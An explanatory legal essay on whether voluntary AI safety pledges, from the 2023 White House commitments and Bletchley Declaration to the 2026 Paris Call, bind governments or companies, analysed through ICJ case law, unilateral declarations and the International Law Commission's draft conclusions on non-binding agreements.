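# Whether voluntary AI safety pledges bind in law, and what a reservation in a joint statement changes

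## The pledges and the legal question they raise

Since July 2023, governments and AI developers have published pledges about the safety of advanced AI. A pledge here means any public statement by a government or company that it will or will not do something about AI safety, whatever the statement's legal status. Developers have promised to test their models before release, publish safety frameworks and keep the ability to shut a model down. Governments have promised to work together on evaluation and share information about incidents. Nearly all of these pledges are called "voluntary". The legal question is whether a government or developer that breaks one has broken the law.

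A pledge is voluntary if nobody was compelled to make it, but a voluntary promise can still be legally binding. States choose to enter treaties and companies choose to sign contracts, and both are bound afterwards. Whether an AI safety pledge binds therefore depends on who made it, to whom, in what words, and how others responded to it.

### Six texts

Most of the main pledges are joint statements, single texts that several participants issue or endorse. A participant can be a State, an organisation or a company. "Party" is a narrower word, which lawyers keep for treaties and lawsuits. At the start, the most important features of each text are the operative verb, which expresses the promise, and any wording about legal status or later change. The verb matters because "we commit to" is a different undertaking from "we recognise the importance of".

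The newest of the six is the Paris Call of 9 November 2026, which the French presidency published as *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (Élysée, 2026). The table's entry for the New Delhi Declaration, which closed a five-day summit in February 2026, is based on the account in The Brussels Times.

| Pledge | Participants | Operative verb | Words on legal status | Words allowing change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
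| White House commitments, 21 July 2023 | Seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | "commit to" | "voluntary" | To stay in effect until regulation covers substantially the same issues |
| Bletchley Declaration, 1 November 2023 | 28 countries and the European Union | "resolve to", "affirm" | None | None, though participants accept that national approaches may differ |
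| Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul, 21 May 2024 | 16 companies at launch | "undertake to", "commit to" | "voluntary" | Approaches "may evolve", with public reasons |
| New Delhi Declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries and two international organisations | Participants "call for" safe AI (press paraphrase) | No binding commitments, according to The Brussels Times | None reported |
| White House accord, 29 September 2026 | The US President and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, xAI | "commitment" (press and think-tank accounts) | Voluntary, by the same accounts | None reported |
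| Paris Call, 9 November 2026 | Six States, ten companies, four civil society groups | "commit to", "agree to", "affirm", "recognize" | None | None |

A participant that uses a permission in the right-hand column to change course has not broken its pledge, whether or not the pledge binds in law. In the Seoul text, the companies undertook to reach three outcomes: to manage the risks of their most capable models, to be accountable for doing so, and to be transparent about it. They may change their methods, including by rewriting their safety frameworks, if they explain the change publicly. A company that quietly stops following its framework breaks the pledge. The firmest promise is also conditional. The companies would not develop or deploy a model if no safeguard could keep its risks below certain thresholds, but each company sets its own thresholds and only has to take account of outside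 views.

The 2023 White House commitments are narrower than their reputation suggests. Where they refer to particular models, they cover only models more powerful overall than any on the market in July 2023. The companies also made the commitments only until regulation covers "substantially the same issues", which leaves room for argument about when they end.

The commitments in the Paris Call vary in strength. Developers commit without qualification to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. They will support independent evaluation only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in keeping with existing practices. They commit outright to set up a fail-safe way of halting any model operations they control, even while a model is still in training or used only inside the company, but they only "acknowledge the risk" of safeguards being removed from openly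 released models. No participant promised to stop at any particular level of danger. Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, singled out the absence of shared risk limits, and the French group CeSIA complained that the text lacks teeth.

More pledges are likely to follow. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants the G20 to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during the United Kingdom's presidency next year. He has named four guardrails for it, including human control over AI systems and independent checks on developers. It is not clear from the announcement whether he wants a binding text.

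### One White House document under two names

The White House accord of September 2026 has two titles. Reports of the signing on 29 September call it the "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, analysed it as a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" that the White House and leading AI companies had recently released.

The document Cato describes and the accord reported in the press are very probably the same. Cato lists four commitments, the first to "robust internal controls". NDTV Profit (September 2026), in "'Robust Internal Control': Trump, Tech Leaders Sign AI Agreement, List Four Steps...", also reported four steps and used almost the same phrase. The Associated Press (September 2026), in "Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development", described internal controls, an external auditor and a board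 committee, all of which appear in Cato's list. Cato gives no date for the document and never calls it an accord, so the match rests on content alone. But two separate texts with the same four promises are unlikely to have come from the same White House within weeks of each other.

According to Cato, each company will set up internal controls to monitor its models' capabilities and behaviour, and will empower an internal team to make sure those controls work. An external auditor will evaluate whether the company has done both. The company chooses its own auditor, who does not need a government licence. An independent committee of the company's board will oversee the internal team and review the auditor's findings.

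Cato likes the flexibility but points out that the document sets duties for industry and none for government. The document lists no sanctions and does not say who decides whether a company's controls are "robust". The lack of government duties also matters legally, because there is no exchange of promises between the US government and the developers if only the developers make them.

### Who signed the Paris Call

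Accounts of who signed in Paris conflict, even between official lists. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six States (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies (Anthropic, Black Forest Labs, Cohere, Domyn, Hugging Face, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI, Sakana AI and Synthesia) and four civil society groups (LawZero, SaferAI, AI Safety Connect and the French institute Ifri). Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), which the Dutch government put online a day later, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, for a total of nine States, but omits Sakana AI and all four civil society groups.

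The Canadian list is more reliable. ASCII.jp's *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) reported that the Japanese government held back from joining, and that Chief Cabinet Secretary Minoru Kihara told reporters on 10 November that it was still considering its response. Ziegler's *Japans Premierministerin fordert mehr KI‑Sicherheit, stimmt internationelen Regeln aber nicht zu* (2026) also reported that Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi did not sign. Stanciuc, writing after the Dutch list appeared, also counted six States and ten companies.

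The Dutch list may just be a list of who attended the meeting. The Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color listed the heads of State and government who took part, based on an Élysée communiqué. With the French host added, its list matches the nine States on the Dutch page. Global News in Canada also counted Japan among the endorsers. The evidence is thinner for Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, because neither government's own position appears in these accounts. Either may still join, since the statement "remains open to new endorsements and is being updated", according to the Canadian page.

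Taking part in the meeting did not imply endorsing the text. The US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, joined the discussion, but the United States did not sign, nor did China, Google or Meta. President Macron nonetheless wrote afterwards that he had obtained commitments "from all" on the meeting's three priorities. A State that attended but did not sign might want to correct the impression that it had made those commitments.

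The published wording also differs. The French and Dutch copies list the areas needing urgent results as transparency, incident reporting, risk management "and verification", while the Canadian copy omits "and verification". The discrepancy matters little in a preamble, but unlike the Paris Call, a multilateral treaty normally has an authenticated text and a depositary, the State or organisation that keeps the original and records who has joined. Anyone who wanted to hold a participant to the Paris Call would first have to show which text it had endorsed, and when.

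### What makes a commitment legal

The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties of 1969, the main treaty on the subject, defines a treaty in substance as a written agreement between States that international law governs, "whatever its particular designation". International organisations can also conclude treaties. The Élysée published the Paris text as a "call", the Dutch government as a "declaration" and the Canadian prime minister's office as a "joint declaration", but none of these names determines whether it is a treaty. That depends on whether the States meant to bind themselves, as shown by the wording and the circumstances.

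Treaties bind only subjects of international law, the bodies that can themselves hold rights and duties under it. These are chiefly States and international organisations. A company is a subject of national law. It can own property, sign contracts and face lawsuits, but it does not become a treaty party by putting its name under a declaration beside a president's. (International law does give companies some rights, for example under investment treaties, but States created those rights by agreeing among themselves.)

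States must perform their treaties in good faith, which means honestly, with regard to the agreement's purpose, and without relying on a reading of the words that would defeat it. Good faith governs how a State carries out an obligation it already has, but does not create one by itself. Breaking a public promise is therefore not unlawful merely because it is done in bad faith, since the duty to keep the promise must come from another source.

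Commitments come in three strengths, and the difference between them lies mainly in what may follow a breach.

A State that breaks a legal commitment is responsible under international law and must end the breach and make good the injury. An injured State may, within limits, respond with countermeasures, which are acts that would otherwise be unlawful, such as suspending its own performance of another obligation. But there may be no court that can rule on even a clear breach, because the International Court of Justice (ICJ), which decides legal disputes between States, can hear a case only if both States have consented to its jurisdiction.

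If a participant breaks a political commitment, the others can protest, exclude it from later meetings or withdraw cooperation that they were never obliged to give. These consequences can be serious, but the others may not claim compensation or take countermeasures, because no legal duty has been breached. States make such commitments all the time, often in what lawyers call non-legally binding agreements, which are written agreements between States or international organisations that do not themselves create rights or obligations under international law. Stuart Russell, the computer scientist, conceded to AFP that the New Delhi AI commitments might not be very substantial, but thought it mattered most that governments were making commitments at all. Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing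 against the content of the Paris Call, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up. These views are compatible, because a promise can be politically useful without giving anyone a legal remedy.

A moral commitment relies only on conscience and reputation. NDTV Profit reports that President Trump described the September accord this way, calling it "morally binding". The phrase has no technical legal meaning. A court might treat it as evidence that the speaker had no legal duty in mind, or might give it no weight.

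Drafters who want a text to be a political commitment rather than a legal one can say so in the text. Three days after the Paris meeting, British and Norwegian ministers signed the *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, which the Cabinet Office published. It includes a non-binding clause, which states that it "does not create rights or obligations under international or domestic law". The next sentences make cooperation subject to each side's laws, policies and resources, and preserve each side's rights and obligations under other international agreements. The latter provision is a without-prejudice clause, which protects existing rights and positions rather than preventing new obligations.

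Norway also signed the Paris Call, which, like the Bletchley Declaration, has neither clause. Perhaps nobody thought a disclaimer necessary in a summit declaration that companies were also signing. Or perhaps a State that adds a disclaimer to one text and omits it from another in the same week accepts some legal risk in the second. The first reading seems much more natural for Paris, given how loose most of its wording is. But it is an inference, and Global News made the same one when it called the text a "non-binding communiqué", words the participants did not use in it.

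### Who makes the promise

Only States and international organisations issued the Bletchley and New Delhi declarations. All of them are subjects of international law, so they could create legal obligations through such a text. The obstacle is the content. At Bletchley the participants mostly "resolved" to keep talking, to support research and to develop policies that might differ from country to country, and it is hard to name an act that would plainly breach such a promise.

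Company pledges, by contrast, are often concrete, but companies are not subjects of international law. The White House published the 2023 commitments, and the British and South Korean governments announced the Seoul ones, but announcing a company's promise does not make it the government's own. A developer that breaks its Seoul commitments therefore breaches no treaty, though it may break national law, such as the rules against misleading consumers or investors. Cato relays the suggestion that, because the promises in the September accord are public, federal agencies such as the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, could punish companies that fail to keep them. Although a president signed that accord alongside six companies, it is in substance a company pledge, because only the companies took on duties. It could not be a treaty in any event, since only one State signed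 it.

The Paris Call mixes promises for governments with promises for companies. ABC Color reported that the French presidency called it the first declaration to bring together commitments from AI companies for a coordinated international response to the risks of the most advanced models. Each sentence has to be read separately to see who would carry it out. For example, only governments can fulfill the promise that "policy makers" will offer whistleblowers secure and confidential channels, while the promise to build shutdown mechanisms into AI systems depends on the companies that make them.

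Other sentences begin with "we", and their meaning depends on the participant. For a developer, "We commit to ensure strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" is a promise to obey the standards of the national authorities, while for a State it looks like a promise to enforce them. A State with no such standards could reply that it has nothing to enforce yet, which leaves a large gap in what sounds like one of the strongest lines of the text.

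Press summaries tend to blur these distinctions. ABC Color reported that policy makers committed to clarifying who is responsible for large-scale damage, but in the copy on Government.nl they only "recognize the need" for legal frameworks to do so. A government that passed no such law would not have violated that part of the text it signed.

### Four routes from words to obligation

Under international law, a State's words or silence can bind it in four main ways when nobody has signed anything called a treaty.

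A shared text is a binding agreement between two or more States if they intended it to create obligations between them, whatever they called it. A unilateral declaration binds the State that makes it if the statement is public and the State intends to be bound, even without a promise in return. Estoppel prevents a State from going back on a clear representation once another State has legitimately relied on it to its own detriment. Under the doctrine of acquiescence, a State's silence may count as consent if the circumstances called for a response.

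Whether an agreement or a unilateral declaration binds a State depends largely on whether the State intended to be bound. Estoppel and acquiescence depend more on what other States could reasonably conclude from its conduct, so they could still bind a State that never meant to be bound. A State can try to protect itself with a reservation of position, an express statement that a text leaves its legal position unaffected. This differs from a treaty reservation, with which a State excludes or modifies part of a treaty it is joining. None of these four doctrines turns a company's own promise into an obligation under international law. A claim over a developer's conduct has to be brought under national law, or against a State that has made itself responsible for that conduct.

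## When a joint statement is itself a binding agreement

A joint statement's name does not determine whether it is a treaty, so judges have to look for an intention to be bound. They have held that a memorandum of understanding and the signed minutes of a meeting were treaties, and that a document two presidents signed under the title "Convention" had no legal force.

The States concerned must share the intention to be bound. One State's private belief about what it was signing counts for little, because the others could not have known it. Judges therefore rely on what all the States could see: the text, the circumstances in which the States adopted it, and how they treated it afterwards. These sometimes conflict, and the cases differ mainly in how much weight the judges gave to each.

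### A communiqué, some minutes and a memorandum

In May 1975 the prime ministers of Greece and Turkey met in Brussels. Among other matters, their countries disputed the right to exploit the continental shelf, the seabed under the Aegean Sea. After the meeting, the prime ministers gave the press a joint communiqué, neither signed nor initialled, which said they had "decided" that the ICJ should resolve the dispute. Greece took the case to the Court on its own the following year. Turkey replied that a joint communiqué was not an agreement under international law.

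In its 1978 *Aegean Sea Continental Shelf* judgment, the Court rejected Turkey's general point, saying it knew of no rule that would stop a joint communiqué from being an agreement to go to court. It then looked at the communiqué's actual terms and the circumstances. In the months before the Brussels meeting, the two governments had been discussing a special agreement, a treaty by which two States jointly submit a dispute to the Court. Turkey had never accepted that Greece could sue alone. The Court therefore read "decided" to mean that the two States would go to The Hague jointly once they had settled the terms of a special agreement, and their later exchanges fitted that reading. The prime ministers had not made an immediate and unqualified commitment to accept a case brought by one side, so the Court had no jurisdiction.

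Lawyers often cite the judgment as the classic example of a non-binding communiqué. *Second report on non-legally binding international agreements* (Forteau, 2025) counts it among the cases in which the Court held a text not to be legally binding but took care to preserve its role. The Court's finding was a little narrower. It left the two governments to consider what effect, if any, the communiqué should have in their further efforts to reach a settlement. The judgment matters for summit declarations because a strong verb in a text issued by two heads of government was not enough to bind them on the disputed point. The diplomatic record showed that they had not agreed on it.

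Forteau's other example is Bolivia's claim that Chile had to negotiate over Bolivian access to the sea. Bolivia relied, among much else, on a declaration that the two presidents signed at Charaña in 1975, in which they agreed to continue their dialogue on the matter. The Court held in 2018 that the declaration could have been a treaty if the presidents had expressed an intention to be bound, or if the Court could have inferred one. But despite both presidents' signatures, the Court considered it a political document because of its overall language, which included references to fraternity and solidarity.

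The ICJ treated signed minutes differently in a case between Qatar and Bahrain, which had argued for decades over the Hawar Islands, other territory and their maritime boundary. In December 1990 their foreign ministers and Saudi Arabia's signed the minutes of a meeting in Doha. The ministers reaffirmed earlier commitments, gave the Saudi king until May 1991 to find a settlement, and agreed that the dispute could go to the ICJ after that. Qatar filed its case in July 1991. Bahrain's foreign minister later stated that he had never thought he was committing his country to a legally binding agreement. He said that he had been willing to sign a record of a political understanding, and that under Bahrain's constitution a treaty about territory took effect only once it became law.

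In *Qatar v. Bahrain* (1994), the International Court of Justice held that minutes signed by the foreign ministers were an international agreement because they listed commitments to which the governments had consented, rather than merely summarising a discussion. The Court saw no need to ask what the ministers had privately intended. Bahrain's minister had signed a text recording commitments, some for immediate application, so he could not later say that he had meant only a political understanding.

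Bahrain also pointed out that Qatar had not registered the minutes with the United Nations until June 1991, shortly before it sued. Article 102 of the UN Charter requires States to register their treaties with the UN Secretariat. The Court held that failing to register an agreement, or registering it late, does not affect its validity. It also did not matter whether Qatar had followed its own constitutional procedures for treaties. Even if Qatar had not thought at the time that it was making a treaty, the terms of the text would prevail.

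*Qatar v. Bahrain* ought to worry officials more than *Aegean Sea* does, because ministers who meet about AI safety are quite likely to sign "agreed minutes" or "agreed conclusions" without treaty lawyers in the room. If the document lists who will do what and by when, another government would cite *Qatar v. Bahrain* as precedent that it is binding.

The memorandum in *Somalia v. Kenya* looked more like a treaty. Each State wanted to make a submission to the UN commission that examines claims to the outer continental shelf, and each needed the other not to object. In April 2009 a Kenyan and a Somali minister signed a "memorandum of understanding" that neither State would object, which was to "enter into force" upon signature. Somalia's parliament later rejected it. When Somalia sued over the maritime boundary, Kenya relied on the memorandum to try to keep the case out of court, while Somalia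 argued that it had no legal effect.

The Court held in 2017 that the memorandum was a treaty. It was a written document recording the two States' agreement on points governed by international law, and its entry-into-force provision indicated that they meant it to bind them. Kenya had asked the UN to register it, and Somalia had not protested for almost five years. The Somali minister had written authority from his prime minister to sign. The parliamentary vote did not change this, because the memorandum did not require ratification and a State can rarely escape a treaty by pointing to its own constitutional rules. It would have to show that a rule of fundamental importance was broken and that the breach should have been obvious to the other side.

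Kenya nonetheless lost its objection. It read one paragraph of the memorandum, about the future boundary agreement, as a promise to settle the matter by negotiation alone. The Court found that the memorandum bound both States but did not contain that obligation. Similarly, a government might persuade a court that an AI declaration is a treaty and still find that the other government had promised only to cooperate.

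Registration is evidence of the States' intention, but it is never a condition of an agreement's validity. Late registration did not affect the validity of the agreement in *Qatar v. Bahrain*. In *Somalia v. Kenya*, registration helped to show how both States had understood the text.

### A signed "Convention" that was not a treaty

Gabon and Equatorial Guinea asked the ICJ which legal texts governed their disputed islands and boundaries. Gabon relied mainly on a "Convention" that it said the two presidents had signed at Bata in September 1974. Gabon had first produced the document in 2003 and could offer only copies.

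On 19 May 2025 the Court held that the Bata document was not a treaty with the force of law. The document had nearly everything that the Brussels communiqué lacked, including a formal title, articles and presidential signatures. But a closing note left some of its articles for redrafting, and for decades afterwards the two States went on negotiating about the same islands and boundaries without treating the 1974 text as having settled them.

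The Gabon case can be reconciled with *Qatar v. Bahrain*, where the Court held that the terms of a signed text prevail over what a State later claims to have thought. The Bahraini minister was explaining his own state of mind after a dispute had broken out. In the Gabon case, the text left some matters unresolved, and the evidence was how both governments had behaved over a long period. Shared conduct is better evidence of a common intention than one minister's recollection.

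The judgment may not reach far beyond its facts. Santalova, an assistant to the Russian member of the UN's International Law Commission, reports in *The 77th Session of the ILC through the Eyes of Research Assistants* that several members urged caution in this year's debates about applying the judgment to non-binding agreements generally. They pointed out that the main question before the Court was whether the Bata document was a finished treaty or only a draft of one. A summit declaration is usually a finished text, and the doubt is whether it is a treaty or a non-binding agreement.

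### The United Kingdom and Rwanda exchange notes

The most recent example is an exchange of diplomatic notes between the United Kingdom and Rwanda. According to the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Award* (2026), the two countries first set out their plan to move asylum seekers to Rwanda in a memorandum of understanding of April 2022, which was expressly not binding in international law. In the notes, exchanged the same day, the United Kingdom proposed financial arrangements, and Rwanda replied that these were "acceptable" and that the two notes would "place on record the understanding of our two Governments".

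Those arrangements set exact sums for British payments into a Rwandan development fund: £240 million in the first year, £100 million in the second, and £50 million in each of the next three, with £120 million due within ten days of signing. Precision is normally a sign that States mean to be bound, but it cannot be the whole test, because these sums supported a memorandum that both governments had declared non-binding.

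In December 2023 the United Kingdom and Rwanda signed a treaty, the Asylum Partnership Agreement, which entered into force in April 2024 and provided for arbitration of disputes. In June 2024 they agreed new financial terms under it by another exchange of notes. The United Kingdom then suspended the planned removals. On 13 and 14 November 2024 the two governments exchanged notes about what should happen to the money, and Rwanda again replied that the proposed arrangements were "acceptable". Rwanda later sent the United Kingdom a notice rescinding those arrangements, and in November 2025 it began an arbitration to recover, among other things, two payments of £50 million.

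Rwanda did not get the two payments, because its reply of November 2024 had ended them and the notice of rescission did not restore them. This is consistent with the general law of treaties, under which a State normally cannot cancel an agreement with another State unilaterally. If Rwanda wanted to be able to withdraw, it needed to include that condition in its reply.

The 2022 and 2024 replies used the same ordinary adjective, but the first concerned a non-binding memorandum, while the second accepted a change to payments due under a treaty. A government that accepts such a change is altering its legal rights, however informal its language. One arbitrator dissented, and the award binds only the two States in the case. But two of the three arbitrators, Peter Tomka and Joan Donoghue, are former presidents of the ICJ, so other tribunals will probably take the award seriously.

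### What the International Law Commission has adopted so far

The International Law Commission (ILC), the UN body of experts that codifies international law, has had non-legally binding agreements on its programme since 2023. On 5 June 2026 it provisionally adopted five draft conclusions on the subject, according to its *Daily Bulletin* (2026). The ILC's texts carry weight with courts and governments but are not themselves law. Forteau, the French member quoted above, is the Special Rapporteur, who writes the reports and proposes the drafts.

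Governments wanted the ILC to be cautious on this topic. Some 50 delegations commented on it at the UN in 2024, and according to Forteau's summary, they commonly worried that new rules would make informal agreements less flexible. Israel preferred a report to conclusions of any kind. Austria questioned the term "conclusions" because the ILC had used it for topics about the sources of law, and non-binding agreements are not a source of law.

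Draft conclusion 1 reflects this caution by limiting the project to "elements of clarification". Fife (2026), who chaired the drafting committee, explained in his statement presenting the text, *Non-Legally Binding International Agreements*, that the committee had considered promising "clear guidance" but decided against it to avoid seeming prescriptive. Under draft conclusion 2, the ILC's work does not affect the rules or procedures that States and international organisations follow in drafting and adopting these texts, so a foreign ministry with its own manual on the subject can keep using it.

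Draft conclusion 3 defines a non-legally binding international agreement as a written text between States or international organisations that creates no rights or obligations. It adds to these familiar elements that the text must have no "other binding legal effects", and it qualifies the whole definition with the words "as such" and "under international law". The definition also covers agreements made by government bodies, territorial units and State agencies that may enter into them, so it would include a memorandum between two national AI safety institutes. The drafters deliberately left out "other entities" because readers might have taken the phrase to include private bodies. The project does not address the questions raised by texts that companies also sign, such as the Paris Call.

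The drafters included "as such" because a text that creates no obligations can still matter in law, for example by showing how States understand an existing treaty. Suppose that several governments are parties to a treaty on dangerous exports and later jointly declare that it covers the weights of certain AI models (the numerical files that make a trained model work). The declaration might create no new duty, but a court could consider it when interpreting the existing one. Santalova reports that members also discussed how such agreements help form customary law and prepare the way for later treaties. They were warier about estoppel and good faith. The drafters added "under international law" because the same text might have binding effects under a participant's national law.

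Under draft conclusion 4, whether an international agreement is binding depends on whether the participants intended to be legally bound. They may state their intention expressly, and under draft conclusion 5, an express statement in the text that it is not binding is "normally sufficient". If they have not stated their intention, it can be established from a list of relevant elements, which must be assessed as a whole and separately for each agreement.

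The committee replaced "any intention" with "an intention" to make clear that the participants have to share it. It chose "can be established" over "may", partly because a common intention sometimes cannot be found. It also decided not to tie the test to the moment of adoption, because participants who join later may not share the intention of those who negotiated the text. The Paris Call could have this problem because it stays open to new endorsements.

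The most useful part of the text, the list of elements, is still blank. It has placeholders for conclusions that Forteau is to propose next year, and Santalova expects the list to be indicative and non-exhaustive. Until then, anyone who wants to know how to weigh a signature against a vague verb has to consult the cases.

It is also unclear what happens if one provision of a non-binding text is meant to bind. Forteau argued in his third report that such a provision automatically turns the agreement into a treaty. In the ILC's debate, Louis Savadogo of Burkina Faso offered two counterexamples from the law on piracy, the Yaoundé Code of Conduct and the Jeddah Amendment to the Djibouti Code of Conduct. Each is expressly non-binding except for one provision, on mutual assistance in the Yaoundé Code and on consultations in the Jeddah Amendment. Forteau promised to deal with such cases in the commentary.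 This matters for AI declarations because their sentences vary so much in strength that one might qualify as an obligation when the rest plainly do not.

All of these conclusions are provisional, and the International Law Commission (ILC) can still change any of them in light of what governments tell it. The ILC adopted the chapter on this topic in its annual report on 27 July 2026 and issued the final version of the report on 14 September. The UN General Assembly's legal committee (the Sixth Committee) took up the report between 26 and 28 October, according to the committee's *Report of the International Law Commission* (2026).

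### The Bletchley and New Delhi declarations under the test

Neither declaration is known to state expressly whether it is legally binding, so the test has to rely on their wording and circumstances. According to Santalova, ILC members stressed that the absence of a disclaimer does not by itself show that a text is legally binding.

The main lines of the Bletchley Declaration are set out below.

| Subject | Verb | Who would have to act | How a State could break it |
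|---|---|---|---|
| AI should be safe, human-centric, trustworthy and responsible | "affirm" | Nobody in particular | It could not; this is a statement of opinion |
| Developers of frontier AI have a strong responsibility for its safety | "affirm" | Companies | It could not; the responsibility is the developers' |
| Openness about plans to measure and control harmful capabilities | "encourage" | "All relevant actors" | It could not; encouragement is all that is offered |
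| Cooperation on the risks of frontier AI | "resolve to intensify and sustain" | Participants | Perhaps by refusing all cooperation |
| National policies based on risk | An agenda that "will focus on" them | Participants | Hardly at all, since approaches "may differ" |
| An international network of research on frontier AI safety | "resolve to support" | Participants | Perhaps by giving no support of any kind |
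| A global dialogue on AI | "resolve to sustain" | Participants | Perhaps by leaving every such forum |
| Another meeting in 2024 | "look forward to" | Participants | It could not; this is a hope |

The only date in these lines goes with the weakest verb. The participants look forward to meeting again within a year, though they could easily have promised to do so. Where they "resolved" to do something, they specified no amount, deadline or responsible body, and they qualified their promise to act on frontier risks with "as appropriate".

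One can still argue that the four lines of the Bletchley Declaration that contain "resolve" or set an agenda for joint work are binding. International law recognises obligations to negotiate and to cooperate, which are often just as open-ended. "Resolve" is also not obviously weaker than "decided" in the Brussels communiqué, which the Court was willing to examine as a possible agreement. The Declaration's vagueness therefore does not, in principle, prevent it from being a treaty.

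In the Bolivian case, however, the Court required the same proof of intention for a duty to negotiate as for any other legal obligation, and there is very little such proof for the Bletchley Declaration. The declaration came out of a two-day summit. It ends with a list of the countries "represented" and has no signatures. It has no provisions on entry into force, withdrawal or disputes. No participant is known to have registered it with the UN or put it through its national procedure for treaties.

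Later conduct also suggests that the Bletchley participants did not regard their text as a treaty. In February 2025 the United States and the United Kingdom, which had hosted the Bletchley summit, declined to sign the declaration of the Paris AI summit. Other governments were disappointed, but none is known to have claimed that the two had broken a legal duty to sustain cooperation. One refusal to sign would have been a weak basis for such a claim, but if the participants had considered the Bletchley text a treaty, one of them might have cited it then.

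The case that the New Delhi Declaration is binding looks even weaker, if the press paraphrase "call for" reflects its wording. A participant that calls for something undertakes nothing unless it also promises to do its part. The press accounts mention neither a dispute clause nor a provision on entry into force. A journalist's description is not evidence of what the participants intended, and a single firm undertaking elsewhere in the declaration would need its own analysis. But a court would need much clearer words to find a common intention to be bound in a declaration that so many governments endorsed at the end of a large public summit.

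### Wording that would change the result

The Bletchley participants could have turned their promise of cooperation into an obligation with one sentence: "Each participating State shall notify the others of a serious AI incident within 72 hours of learning of it." This specifies who must act, what they must do and by when. If the declaration also defined "serious AI incident", a tribunal could fairly easily tell whether a State had complied. The sentence would resemble the commitments in the Doha minutes far more than anything in the declaration does.

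Word choice, especially "shall", is an important sign of whether a joint statement is meant to bind. British government practice reserves "shall", "agree" and "enter into force" for treaties, and uses "will" and "come into effect" for memoranda that are not meant to bind. The April 2022 notes between the United Kingdom and Rwanda follow this practice, referring to "participants", an "understanding" and arrangements that "will come into effect". Other governments are less consistent. Fife noted that the same term can have different meanings in the practice of different States, so an AI declaration negotiated among dozens of them should not rely on wording alone to show whether it binds.

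Final clauses would make the intention to be bound much clearer. In *Somalia v. Kenya*, the ICJ treated a provision that the document "enters into force" on signature as evidence of a treaty. Signature by people with written authority to bind their States would be further evidence. A clause sending disputes to arbitration or to the ICJ would probably be the strongest evidence, because States have little reason to provide for legal proceedings over promises with no legal force. It would also supply the consent to jurisdiction that a court needs before it can hear a claim of breach.

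Some changes would do less to make the declaration binding than their drafters might hope. Renaming it a "convention" would not be enough, as Gabon's case showed. Replacing "resolve" with "commit" would strengthen the tone but still leave it unclear what each State had to do. Registering the declaration afterwards would help only if the other participants did not object, because a prompt objection from a government would remove most of the registration's value as evidence.

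Governments can also leave a declaration as it is and create the obligation afterwards. For example, one government that took part in the Bletchley summit might send another a note proposing that, from a fixed date, each give the other's evaluators access to its test results on new models. If the other replied that it agreed, the two notes could be a treaty between them, even though the declaration was not, and would bind nobody else. An official who wanted only to record a plan for cooperation would need to make that clear in the reply.

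## When one State's declaration binds it

Under the doctrine of unilateral declarations, a State can bind itself without receiving a promise in return. This matters for AI because presidents and ministers say much more about AI safety in speeches and press conferences than in agreed texts. However, the ICJ has seldom found such a statement binding, and the leading case in which it did remains controversial.

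Lawyers usually trace the doctrine to the Ihlen declaration. In 1919 Norway's foreign minister, Nils Ihlen, told a Danish diplomat that Norway would make no difficulties over Denmark's claim to the whole of Greenland. Norway later claimed part of eastern Greenland, and in 1933 the ICJ's predecessor, the Permanent Court of International Justice, held that Ihlen's words prevented Norway from contesting Danish sovereignty. The case is a weak precedent for promises made for nothing in return, because Denmark had offered not to oppose Norway's claim to Spitsbergen and Ihlen may have been completing a bargain. The International Law Commission (2006) acknowledged that lawyers still disagree about whether his statement was a unilateral declaration.

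### The French nuclear tests

The leading judgment is the International Court of Justice's *Nuclear Tests (Australia v. France)* (1974). In May 1973 Australia and New Zealand each sued France over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Australia asked the Court to declare that further tests would be unlawful and to order France not to carry them out. France replied that the Court manifestly had no jurisdiction and took no part in the hearings, but the judges could consider a series of public statements France had made about the tests in 1974.

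| Date | Speaker and setting | Statement |
|---|---|---|
| 8 June | Communiqué from the President's office | France will be able to move to underground explosions after this summer's tests |
| 10 June | Note from the French embassy in Wellington to New Zealand's foreign ministry | The coming atmospheric tests will be the last "in the normal course of events" |
| 25 July | The President, at a press conference | He had made it clear that this round of atmospheric tests "would be the last" |
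| 16 August | The Minister of Defence, on French television | The government has done its best to make the 1974 atmospheric tests the last |
| 25 September | The Foreign Minister, at the UN General Assembly | France has taken steps to continue its programme underground "as early as next year" |
| 11 October | The Minister of Defence, at a press conference | There will be no atmospheric tests in 1975, and France is ready to test underground |

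Most of these statements sound more like plans than promises. The embassy's phrase "in the normal course of events" also left France room for exceptions. At the October press conference, the Minister of Defence agreed when someone remarked that he had not repeated the phrase. The Court gave weight to this exchange because, together with the President's statement in July, it showed that France no longer attached any such condition.

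On 26 September, Australia's Attorney-General told the Senate that France taking steps to test underground was different from France giving an assurance that atmospheric tests were over. He said that "in legal terms" Australia had nothing from France that protected it.

On 20 December 1974 the Court held, by nine votes to six, that France had undertaken to conduct no more atmospheric nuclear tests in the South Pacific. Australia's claim therefore no longer had any object, so the Court never decided whether the tests had been lawful.

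### Why France was bound without a bargain

The International Court of Justice held that a State's public statement binds it if the State makes the statement intending to be bound. Nobody has to accept the statement, give anything in exchange or react to it. Requiring acceptance would turn a unilateral declaration into an agreement.

The informality of the French statements did not matter either, because a State can bind itself orally as well as in writing. The President's public statements were acts of the French State because of his office. The Court read them together with his ministers' statements, so it did not have to find one sentence that amounted to a promise.

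The Court based the binding force of such a declaration on good faith, which it said is also the basis of the rule that States must keep their treaties. Since good faith creates no obligation by itself, the State must first have intended to be bound. Good faith then explains why other governments may rely on the declaration and require the State to comply.

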